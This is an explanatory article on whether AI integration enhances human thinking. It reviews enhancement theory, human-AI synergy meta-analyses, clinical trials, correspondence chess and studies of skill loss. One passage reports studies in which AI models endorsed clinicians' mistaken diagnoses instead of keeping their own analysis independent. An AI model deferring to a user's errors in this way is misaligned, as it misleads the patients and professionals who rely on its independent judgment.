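# Outcomes of human cognitive enhancement through AI integration

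## What does it mean to add machine intelligence to human thought?

Cognitive enhancement is any change that lets a person reason, learn, remember or decide better than they otherwise could. Examples range from coffee, which helps for an hour or two, to schooling, which helps for decades. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have also proposed handing part of the mental work to a machine while the person stays in charge of the overall task. The older literature calls this intelligence amplification, meaning the use of machines to extend human thinking rather than replace it. Today the machine is often an artificial intelligence (AI) system. AI integration means the regular use of such a system as part of a person's thinking, through a screen, by voice or by a link to the brain. Autonomous AI, by contrast, does the work without a person taking part in each step.

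Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define enhancement as extending the mind's core capacities by improving an information-processing system inside or outside the head. The core capacities are perception, attention, understanding, memory, and the use of information to reason and act. Repairing a specific defect is therapy rather than enhancement, and learning one narrow skill doesn't count as enhancement either. An enhanced person doesn't have to be exceptional. Someone born with a poor memory could improve it and still remember less than a person with early Alzheimer's disease who started from a higher level.

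External tools don't fit neatly into the "core capacities" requirement. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) observed that drugs and other biomedical methods typically improved performance on some laboratory test by 10 to 20 per cent, but across many kinds of task. Memory tricks could improve performance on a particular memorization task by more than 1,000 per cent but did little elsewhere, and external tools tended to be just as specialized. This trade-off between large gains and broad ones applies less clearly to an AI system that can draft a letter, explain a proof and find a fault in a program, because it is an external tool with broad effects. Definitions of enhancement differ on whether such a tool improves the *person*.

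### The calculator objection

In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) reserve the word "enhancement" for technology that changes how a person functions, by raising an ability beyond the normal range or adding a new one. A calculator gives the right answer to a long multiplication but is not an enhancement, because it takes over the reasoning and leaves the user no better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class of technologies that improve decisions or mental performance by any route. This class includes enhancements, and they call the rest "sheer" augmentation. They suspect that most near-term AI advisers are sheer augmentation.

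One answer draws on the extended mind thesis, the claim that an object outside the body can be part of someone's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark requires that such an object be reliably available and regularly used, that its owner accept what it provides more or less automatically, and that its information be easy to reach when needed. Erler and Müller imagine a man named Theodore whose phone runs an adviser on moral questions, which he consults everywhere and always follows. If the thesis is correct, the adviser's reasoning is part of Theodore's own reasoning.

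Many philosophers reject the thesis, so it is weak support for the case. The second condition is also odd, because the less Theodore checks the advice, the better his phone qualifies as part of his mind. Yet a person who defers on every serious moral choice, and can only repeat the device's rationale, is Erler and Müller's own example of someone who has failed to develop as a person. They put more weight on a simpler answer, that many uses of AI leave the thinking to the user. An AI adviser can ask Socratic questions, or give reasons that the user weighs and sometimes overrides. Some delegation is also harmless. If Theodore doesn't want to learn investing, he loses little by letting a trusted adviser, human or artificial, manage his retirement savings.

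The practical difference between "enhancing" people and merely "augmenting" them is in what remains when the machine is gone, which depends on how people and machines are joined. Much of the remaining debate is about wording. For example, a firm that wants accurate invoices has no reason to care which term applies to its clerk.

### Three forms of integration

The most common form is an external AI that a person consults. For example, a tenant might paste a lease into a chatbot, ask which clauses are unusual, and then decide whether to sign. Erler and Müller's examples include software that helps doctors diagnose patients and "robo-advisers" that help with financial planning. The person exchanges information with the AI through their eyes, ears and fingers, and can in principle inspect each piece of advice before using it.

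A second possibility is a direct link to the brain. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Some designs need surgically implanted electrodes, and the implants now in use are mainly medical. Others read activity through the scalp. The closest to everyday use is a headband from the company BrainCo, which some Chinese schools have tried out on pupils. It records electrical activity and gives teachers an estimate of each pupil's attention, though critics doubt that such devices measure attention well. Erler and Müller would count a working device as augmentation whether it stimulated the brain to sharpen focus or only alerted wearers when their minds wandered.

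People can also learn from a machine and keep what they learn. Someone who practices Spanish with an AI tutor every evening for a year can still speak it in Madrid with their phone left at the hotel. This kind of learning can physically change the brain without an implant. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that learning to read alters how the brain processes language, and that education and similar methods often leave more permanent neurological changes than drugs do.

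Lasting learning therefore comes closer than the other forms to meeting Erler and Müller's requirement of altered functioning, and it needs no surgery. A brain implant might not meet it at all if the implant only sent questions to a distant AI and returned the answers. Its owner would still be using an external tool, much like a calculator, though with the new ability to operate it by thought. The same AI system can also serve in different roles, as when a chatbot reads the tenant's lease for her one day and teaches her contract law the next.

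### Aided performance and unaided ability

Two measurements distinguish these cases. Aided performance is how well a person does with the AI, and unaided ability is how well the same person does once the AI is removed.

Suppose a bookkeeper answers 100 tax questions in January and a new set of equal difficulty in December. In January she gets 50 right alone and 80 with an AI system. The table shows two ways her year might go.

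| | Alone | With the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| December, after a year of working each problem first and using the AI to check | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| December, after a year of letting the AI answer | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Her employer, who sees only finished work, would notice no change, since her aided performance is 80 throughout. But her unaided ability has risen by 10 points in one case and fallen by 10 in the other. An analyst who measured the AI's value by the difference in the last column would wrongly conclude that it helped her most in the year when she lost skill. Erler and Müller discuss that kind of loss as mental atrophy, in which a capacity weakens because a person has stopped exercising it.

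The definition of enhancement includes the words "than they otherwise could," so we also need to compare the bookkeeper's unaided score with the one she would have reached without AI. Suppose she would have reached 65 by spending the same year with a textbook. Her rise from 50 to 60 is still real, but the AI has left her unaided ability 5 points below where it would have been. Detecting this requires a comparison group, because a before-and-after test shows only the 10-point rise.

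Which measurement matters depends on the setting. Aided performance is the right measure when the AI will always be present and somebody else can catch its errors. Unaided ability matters in an examination, during an outage, and whenever the person has to judge whether the AI is wrong.

### Licklider, Engelbart and Vinge

The early theorists of amplification cared mostly about aided performance. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of a fig tree that depends on one species of insect for pollination while the insect's larvae depend on the tree for food. He wanted people and computers to rely on each other in this way, with people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses and judging the results while computers did the routine searching, calculating and plotting. He distinguished this partnership from older machines that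 only extended the human arm or eye, and from nearly automatic systems whose operators did whatever the engineers could not automate.

Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that one man was an inadequate sample, but the figure gives a sense of the possible scale. If a machine took over the whole 85 per cent and its work needed no checking, the remaining 15 per cent could expand to fill the day, allowing at most six to seven times as much real thinking.

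Licklider also expected the partnership to end. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would first do militarily significant thinking in about 1980. This left roughly five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Two years later the engineer Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated the person and the tools as a single system. He argued that people in a modern culture already get most of their effectiveness from physical artifacts, language, methods, and training in the use of all three, and that a change in any of these can affect the others. Engelbart described an imaginary writing machine that let its user copy and rearrange old text quickly. Drafting would take less effort, so writers could put ideas down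 in any order, sort them out afterwards, and manage more complicated arguments. He also tested the effect of a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and he asked how commerce, government or long written argument would have developed if people had never had anything better.

Engelbart credited the phrase "intelligence amplifier" to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and at first he rejected it because he had no plan to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it on the understanding that a person's native intelligence would not change. In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the trained person together with the language, artifacts and methods, and this whole system should be compared with an unaided human. This answers the calculator objection by attributing the added intelligence to the system rather than to the person alone. But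 if the added intelligence belongs to the system, anyone who can withdraw the tools can also take that intelligence away.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that progress would then accelerate beyond what humans could predict. He thought amplifying human intelligence was "a much easier road" to this than the AI projects most people imagined. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing a human mind, so extending that mind should be simpler than working out what it is and then building another. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended projects such as chess tournaments for human-computer teams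 and computer access away from the desk, and he also discussed direct links to the brain.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes that AI builders must understand the human mind before they can match it. If they can build capable machines without that understanding, much of the advantage of starting from a human disappears. Vinge offered no test of the claim, and his remark about intelligence tests was a guess.

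Vinge had also hoped to find that amplification was the safer approach, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge worried that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that this habit might be out of place in a modern world where losers can adopt the winners' tricks. These worries concern who gets the enhancement and whether others can catch up, not how soon it arrives.

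### Speed, access and stability

Speed is the rate at which people's abilities improve, and it can be judged only by comparison with another rate of change. One such rate is that of ordinary human change. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a long rise in raw intelligence-test scores of about 2.5 IQ points per decade in most Western countries, which they attribute mainly to shifts in particular skills. An enhancement worth five points a decade would be fast by that standard. Licklider's standard was the progress of machines working alone, and compared with that, the same enhancement might be far too slow. Speed also depends on how new tools are introduced. Engelbart expected the market to introduce them gradually as people changed their habits, and he thought a deliberate research program could go considerably faster.

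Access covers how many people have an enhancement and on what terms. These terms include price, but also conditions that a count of users would not show. Erler and Müller mention people who could obtain a device only through a school or employer, employers who might require staff to wear one, and companies that might program an adviser to steer users toward the companies' interests.

A person, company or country that gains a capability first has a stable advantage if rivals cannot catch up by copying, buying or competing. The advantage is contested if rivals can catch up or are already doing so. The diffusion lag is the time between the first group gaining a capability and others gaining it.

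The speed of improvement, the breadth of access and the stability of a lead can each change independently. If a software update raised its users' aided performance by a fifth overnight, the company that wrote it could give it to everyone or keep it for its own staff, so the same speed can come with wide or narrow access. If the company kept it, competitors might reproduce it within three months, or they might never manage to because it depends on data that only the company holds. Few people have access in either case, and only the stability of the lead differs. Wide access doesn't guarantee a contested advantage either, since a billion people can use a product while its owner works with a better version that nobody else can build.

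Speed and stability are the easiest pair to confuse because both involve time. Suppose the leaders improve by one point a year on some test of ability, and everyone else follows the same path two years behind. The gap is two points. If both groups improve by 20 points a year, the same two-year lag produces a gap of 40. The followers are then much further behind in ability, even though they take no longer to copy the leaders. Whether they stay behind depends on what the leaders can do with a 40-point lead, particularly whether they can use it to make the lag longer.

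## Does a person with AI do better than the AI alone?

The bookkeeper in the earlier example answered 50 of 100 tax questions correctly alone and 80 with an AI system. Her employer would also want to know how many the AI answers correctly without her. If it gets 70 right, her involvement adds ten correct answers. If it gets 90 right, her involvement results in ten fewer correct answers, even though she does far better with the AI than without it.

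A person and an AI achieve synergy when they do better together than either does alone. On average in published experiments, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Where law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI work by itself, the useful comparison is still between the person with AI and the person without it, because it shows whether AI helps.

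### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

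The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair did better than either, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI was better, the pair scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. One of the pooled studies found both results with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of that study's tasks.

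| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the pool, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the table. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling an AI that usually can.

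The kind of task mattered too. Pairs did worse by 0.27 on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 on creation tasks such as writing, but this figure came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering generative AI, which produces text and images and includes today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, finding 420 eligible papers. People with generative AI outperformed unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone,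 by 0.35 standard deviations.

The larger shortfall doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the margins of error overlap and the two reviews cover different tasks. Removing outlying experiments reduces the new figure to 0.20, which is still a loss. The evidence on synergy is also thin, since only 54 experiments in the update compared the pair with the AI alone, while 451 compared it with unaided people. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The update's manual checks covered only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

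The 2026 update did change the findings about what helps. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show an effect. In the update, dividing the work this way was associated with larger gains over unaided people and better results on synergy. Explanations from the AI, which had made no detectable difference in the earlier review, were also associated with larger gains over unaided people. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in new experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

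### The condition for synergy

A capable person can make a capable AI's results worse by introducing more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person reviews every answer. If the reviewer corrects four of the ten errors but wrongly overrides six correct answers, the pair gets 88 right, two fewer than the AI alone. The reviewer may still reasonably feel useful, having caught four real mistakes.

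The pair's score is the AI's score plus the errors the person corrects, minus the correct answers the person spoils. The pair therefore beats the AI only if corrections outnumber spoiled answers. To see how this depends on the AI's accuracy, let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The condition is

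*c*(1 − *p*) > *s* × *p*, or equivalently *c*/*s* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

A person improves on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The reviewer in the example corrected 40 per cent of the errors and spoiled about 6.7 per cent of the correct answers, a ratio of six. The same reviewer would raise the score of an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time to 72 per cent, but would lower the score of one that was right 99 per cent of the time to about 93 per cent.

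Real reviewers' habits change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12 per cent. Reviewers who override an AI less often spoil fewer of its correct answers, but they can also correct fewer of its mistakes. As the AI improves, the only errors left may be the ones that are hardest to spot.

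Full synergy also requires the pair to beat the person alone. When the person is better than the AI, as with the bird pictures, the AI has to fix more mistakes than it introduces.

The pair's score is also limited by how many mistakes the person and the AI share. If the person, working alone, would have correctly answered only four of the ten questions the AI got wrong, then choosing perfectly between their answers gives 94 out of 100. The pair can do better only if discussion produces an answer that neither had.

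Conversation can make this worse by removing the AI's independence. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed an AI to analyze each medical case before considering the doctor's opinion, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't keep its analysis separate from that opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this influence directly by giving AI models simulated diagnoses and plans from clinicians. A doctor's input can improve the AI's answer when the doctor is right, but the AI may also endorse the doctor's mistakes.

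### Doctors with AI

Medicine has some of the clearest tests, because researchers can use cases with known diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues that gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, alongside their usual resources. The LLM barely helped them, although it scored far higher alone than the physicians who worked without it.

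One possible reason was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model well. Everett and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy physicians took part. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues later gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

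| Trial | Doctors without AI (%) | Doctors with AI (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | about 90 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 85 (AI first) or 82 (doctor first) | 87 or 90 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

The AI alone has the highest score in each row. The rows can't be compared because the first two trials scored reasoning on a rubric, while the kidney trial counted how often the right diagnosis was among a doctor's top three. The gap in the trial by Everett and colleagues was small enough to be due to chance, and their score for the AI alone, given as 90 in the abstract and 87 in the results, came from only 30 answers. Better design seems to have brought the doctors close to the AI's level, but not above it.

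Doctors in the kidney trial lost far more points by rejecting GPT-5's correct suggestions than by accepting its wrong ones. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a mistaken suggestion.

At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard accuracy measure, yet having access to it did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

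However, deferring more to the AI is only a partial answer, because the AI also makes mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI's responses. They usually caught these, and the combination of AI and cardiologist produced fewer errors overall. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviewed trials of this kind and found factual error rates of roughly 26 to 36 per cent in AI-assisted documentation, so a doctor who accepted every AI-drafted note unread would be taking a serious risk. The review also found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

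How the AI presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians with AI advice did better overall, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses gave them a statistically reliable gain over working without the model. The order of work may matter too. An abstract reposted in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from committing to a judgment first. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two orders, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

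The results above concern answers, not whether patients get better. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who are mid-level practitioners with three years of training (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An AI built into the records system checked the officers' work and raised alerts. Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in that group and 2.0 per cent in the other, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

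Failures were rare in both groups, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. The officers also did not use much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated about 92 per cent of the AI's outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases and not at all in 23 per cent, and the experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72 per cent. The trial had no group in which the AI treated patients alone, so it can't show whether the officers improved on what the AI would have done or made it worse.

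### Patients and novices with AI

Doctors know which facts to give an AI, but the public may not. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that Bean, Mahdi and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the British public on medical scenarios, such as a common cold or gallstones. Participants had to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance. They used either one of three language models or their usual resources, such as a search engine.

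When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the group without them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, while the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The gap was smaller for choosing the right action, at 56.3 per cent for the models alone and under 44.2 per cent for people using them. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. A newer chatbot that asked better questions might narrow the gap, but we can't estimate by how much from this trial.

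*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied physical laboratory work by giving 153 people with little experience eight weeks to attempt a set of demanding biology procedures. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Only 5.2 per cent of the chatbot group completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

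Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a small effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled results across tasks, they estimated that chatbot access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is compatible with a modest benefit or none, but makes a very large benefit unlikely for those models and users. Models of this kind had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but those high scores turned out to be a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the chatbot's help. The trial has no AI-alone score for comparison because a chatbot can't handle laboratory equipment.

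### Pairs that beat both

Synergy also occurs outside bird classification. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts explaining end-of-life care. AI drafts revised by physicians received an estimated 85 per cent of their ratings at four or higher, compared with 65 per cent for physicians' own texts and 53 per cent for the AI's. The study took place at a single center and measured ratings rather than effects on families, but the pair clearly did better than either the physicians or the AI alone. The result also fits the earlier hint that human-AI pairs are better suited to writing than to choosing between options. An editor can keep the good paragraphs in a draft and fix the bad ones, whereas someone choosing a diagnosis has to accept or reject it whole.

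Rajpurkar proposed another approach, in which the AI reads the scans it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. The worked example shows why something like this could help. Suppose 80 of the AI's 100 answers are confident, of which 79 are right, and 20 are doubtful, of which 11 are right. If the reviewer sees only the doubtful 20 and behaves as before, they correct about 3.6 of the nine errors and spoil about 0.7 of the 11 correct answers. The number of correct answers rises from 90 to about 93, whereas reviewing all 100 lowered it to 88.

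The gain depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy, and nobody would catch the one error among the confident answers. A hospital would need to check a sample of those answers from time to time, particularly if its patients or equipment changed.

People might also learn to choose better when to rely on the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that experiments often do too little to help participants learn, and so prevent them from adapting how they work with the AI. If so, results from a single session could understate how well people and AI perform together after practice. The radiologists who grew less likely to reject the AI's findings had two years to adapt, but agreeing more often doesn't show that they agreed when the AI was right. Long practice could also make performance worse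 if reviewers lose the skill they need to catch errors.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess offers a much longer record than any trial. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a chess program during the game. It was the first such event and finished 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of the format. Similar events continued in León, Spain, until 2002. The programs calculated well, but the players could choose which lines the programs examined more deeply and guide them through endgames that needed long-term planning.

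From 2005 to 2008, open "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum devoted to these teams, counts eight such tournaments with $132,000 in prizes, and credits them with ending the belief that a grandmaster with good hardware was bound to win. Skill at running the programs had become valuable in its own right. These players probably met the earlier condition, since they seem to have known enough about the machines' weaknesses to overrule them at the right moments.

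Chess programs then improved. The Spectator Australia describes modern engines as qualitatively stronger than the human world champion, which leaves far fewer machine errors for a person to correct. Human-computer teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and think about a move for days or weeks. A summary on Slashdot reports that 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship were draws, and that human error decided some of the others. If a person's mistake loses a game that the engine would have drawn, the pair has done worse than the engine alone.

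Players still describe doing real work themselves. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an interview promoting a database of games, presents opening research as a joint effort of human and engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, explains why he chose an opening in a World Final game. His opponent had previously handled it inaccurately, and it let Edwards maneuver slowly behind a fixed pawn structure. He was choosing a problem that this opponent might not be prepared to solve. The early teams had beaten the machines at a different task, finding the best move in a given position.

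So people now seem to contribute less during the game and more through preparation and knowledge of the opponent. How much this still helps is uncertain, because every entrant in the championship is a person with an engine, and none is an engine alone. Almost nine in ten games are also drawn, so even a real human improvement would rarely change a result. A fair test would enter an unattended engine with the same hardware and thinking time, and see whether the champions beat it more often than it beat them.

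### Goals, context and responsibility

Defenders of human involvement often reply that scores like these don't measure what people are needed for. Someone still has to decide what the AI should do, tell it about the situation, and answer for the result. Licklider had already assigned goal-setting to people in his proposed partnership.

The experiments don't measure how well people set goals. In every trial described above, the researchers chose the goal, such as a diagnosis or a completed laboratory procedure, and scored how well participants reached it. A bookkeeper who noticed that a client was filing the wrong form might be worth more to the firm than her score on 100 set questions suggests. But these results give no reason to assume that people will always be better than AI at noticing such mistakes.

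They do measure context in part, and here the "AI alone" scores overstate what the AI can do alone. Somebody had already taken a history, examined the patient and decided which findings to include in the written cases that the doctors received. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that such cases, unlike ordinary clinical data, are curated around a single diagnosis. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, users had to supply the context themselves, and results with the same models fell by about 60 percentage points. Good context is evidently valuable, but people don't always supply it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians worked through simulated consultations rather than finished case summaries. They reached a correct diagnosis in 65 per cent of consultations without AI and 75 per cent with it.

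Responsibility is different because its value doesn't depend on accuracy. The Kenyan clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients, according to ReachMD, and the trial measured those patients' outcomes. It did not try to measure the value to a patient of having a person who can explain a decision, apologize for it or lose a license over it. For this reason, a hospital could reasonably prefer the pair that scores 88 to the AI that scores 90. It would lose two correct diagnoses in every hundred and use a doctor's time on each review. It could also look for ways to keep a doctor responsible without having the doctor reconsider every answer.

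## Does working with AI strengthen or weaken a person's own abilities?

A hospital that lets its doctors stop reworking every AI answer saves them time but also gives them less practice at diagnosis. The bookkeeper's unaided score could rise or fall over a year, depending on how she used the AI. Studies of real people have found losses mostly among those who let an AI do the work they were supposed to be learning, and gains mostly among those who used it to explain, question or correct.

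### Practice, memory, framing and feedback

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a shopping list. The simplest reason to expect it to weaken people's abilities is that they practice the task less. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models why this would happen. In the model, a doctor's accuracy is *p*(*se*), where *s* is skill and *e* is effort, and each extra unit of effort adds less accuracy than the one before. A diagnostic AI changes this to *p*(*se* + 1), as if the doctor had already done some of the work. Further effort now adds less accuracy, so a doctor who weighs accuracy against time works less hard and still gets more diagnoses right.

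Nobody in this model loses any skill, because *s* stays the same. A doctor whose AI broke down could go back to working as hard and as well as before. A lasting loss requires the further assumption that skill fades without effort. Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, is skeptical that AI will cause such a loss on a wide scale. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Pillay (2026) reports Gilbert's argument that maps reduced people's incentive to memorize routes but left their capacity to do so intact. A useful test therefore has to measure how well people do without AI when they are trying.

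A tool can also lead people to do more work. Suppose a designer has an 80 per cent chance of finding an improvement each time she looks, and stops the first time she finds none. She will make four improvements on average. If a tool raises the chance to 90 per cent, the average rises to nine. Even if each improvement then takes half the effort, she does more work in total than before. Agrawal and his co-authors allow for this case in a footnote.

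Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, cites a review which found that offloading information to external storage can help with the task at hand but, under some conditions, leaves people remembering less of that information. Ru warns against treating such findings as evidence of a general decline in thinking. Another possible drawback is anchoring, in which the first framing a person reads narrows what they consider afterwards. But an AI can also point out a mistake seconds after it happens, or suggest an idea that none of the person's teachers had.

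### Students and novices

The best-known evidence of loss comes from high-school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 students a standard version of ChatGPT for practice problems, and gave others a version that guided their reasoning without giving answers. *How AI Affects Your Brain According to the Studies* (Romero, 2026) reports that the standard version raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users scored 17 per cent lower on later exams without it. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely prevented the loss, but the practice gains did not carry over to the exam. Students did not notice that they had learned less.

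Adults learning a new programming tool showed a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library they had not used before, for programs that handle several tasks at once. Half could use an AI assistant during two coding tasks, and then everyone took a quiz, which had 14 questions according to DevClass (2026). The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the research. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer correct answers, though reports often describe it as "17 per cent lower".

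The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

The size of the effect varies across other trials, several of which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews. Across trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that people who had used AI later scored about 0.42 standard deviations lower without it than people who had worked alone. This puts the average AI user below about 66 per cent of those who had worked alone. In a trial with 117 participants, Fan and colleagues found that the ChatGPT group wrote better essays, but they found no detectable difference in what people had learned. In a trial by Barcaui, which Romero describes, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying.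 Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored about 58 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for those who had studied traditionally.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested the practice argument more directly by varying how much participants had to pay, in points, for AI help with logic puzzles. Between the first and last phases, the average reward rate rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with each request for help replacing some practice, but the evidence is weak because even the difference between the highest and lowest figures was not statistically significant.

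In most of these trials, people who used AI gained less ability than they would have without it, but they did not lose ability they already had. Showing such a loss would require different evidence.

### Experienced professionals

Researchers call the loss of an existing skill deskilling. The most discussed case is in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, comparing the three months before their clinics introduced it with the three months after. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

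A drop of six patients in every hundred would matter a great deal if lost skill caused it. But critics pointed out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel. The study covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though a real loss of skill should have reduced those too. An earlier randomized trial had also found that this class of AI didn't help doctors detect more, so it is less clear why they would have come to depend on it. *Brainrot* (2026) cites the colonoscopy study as showing that AI substantially reduced doctors' ability, but a contested before-and-after comparison can't support a conclusion that firm.

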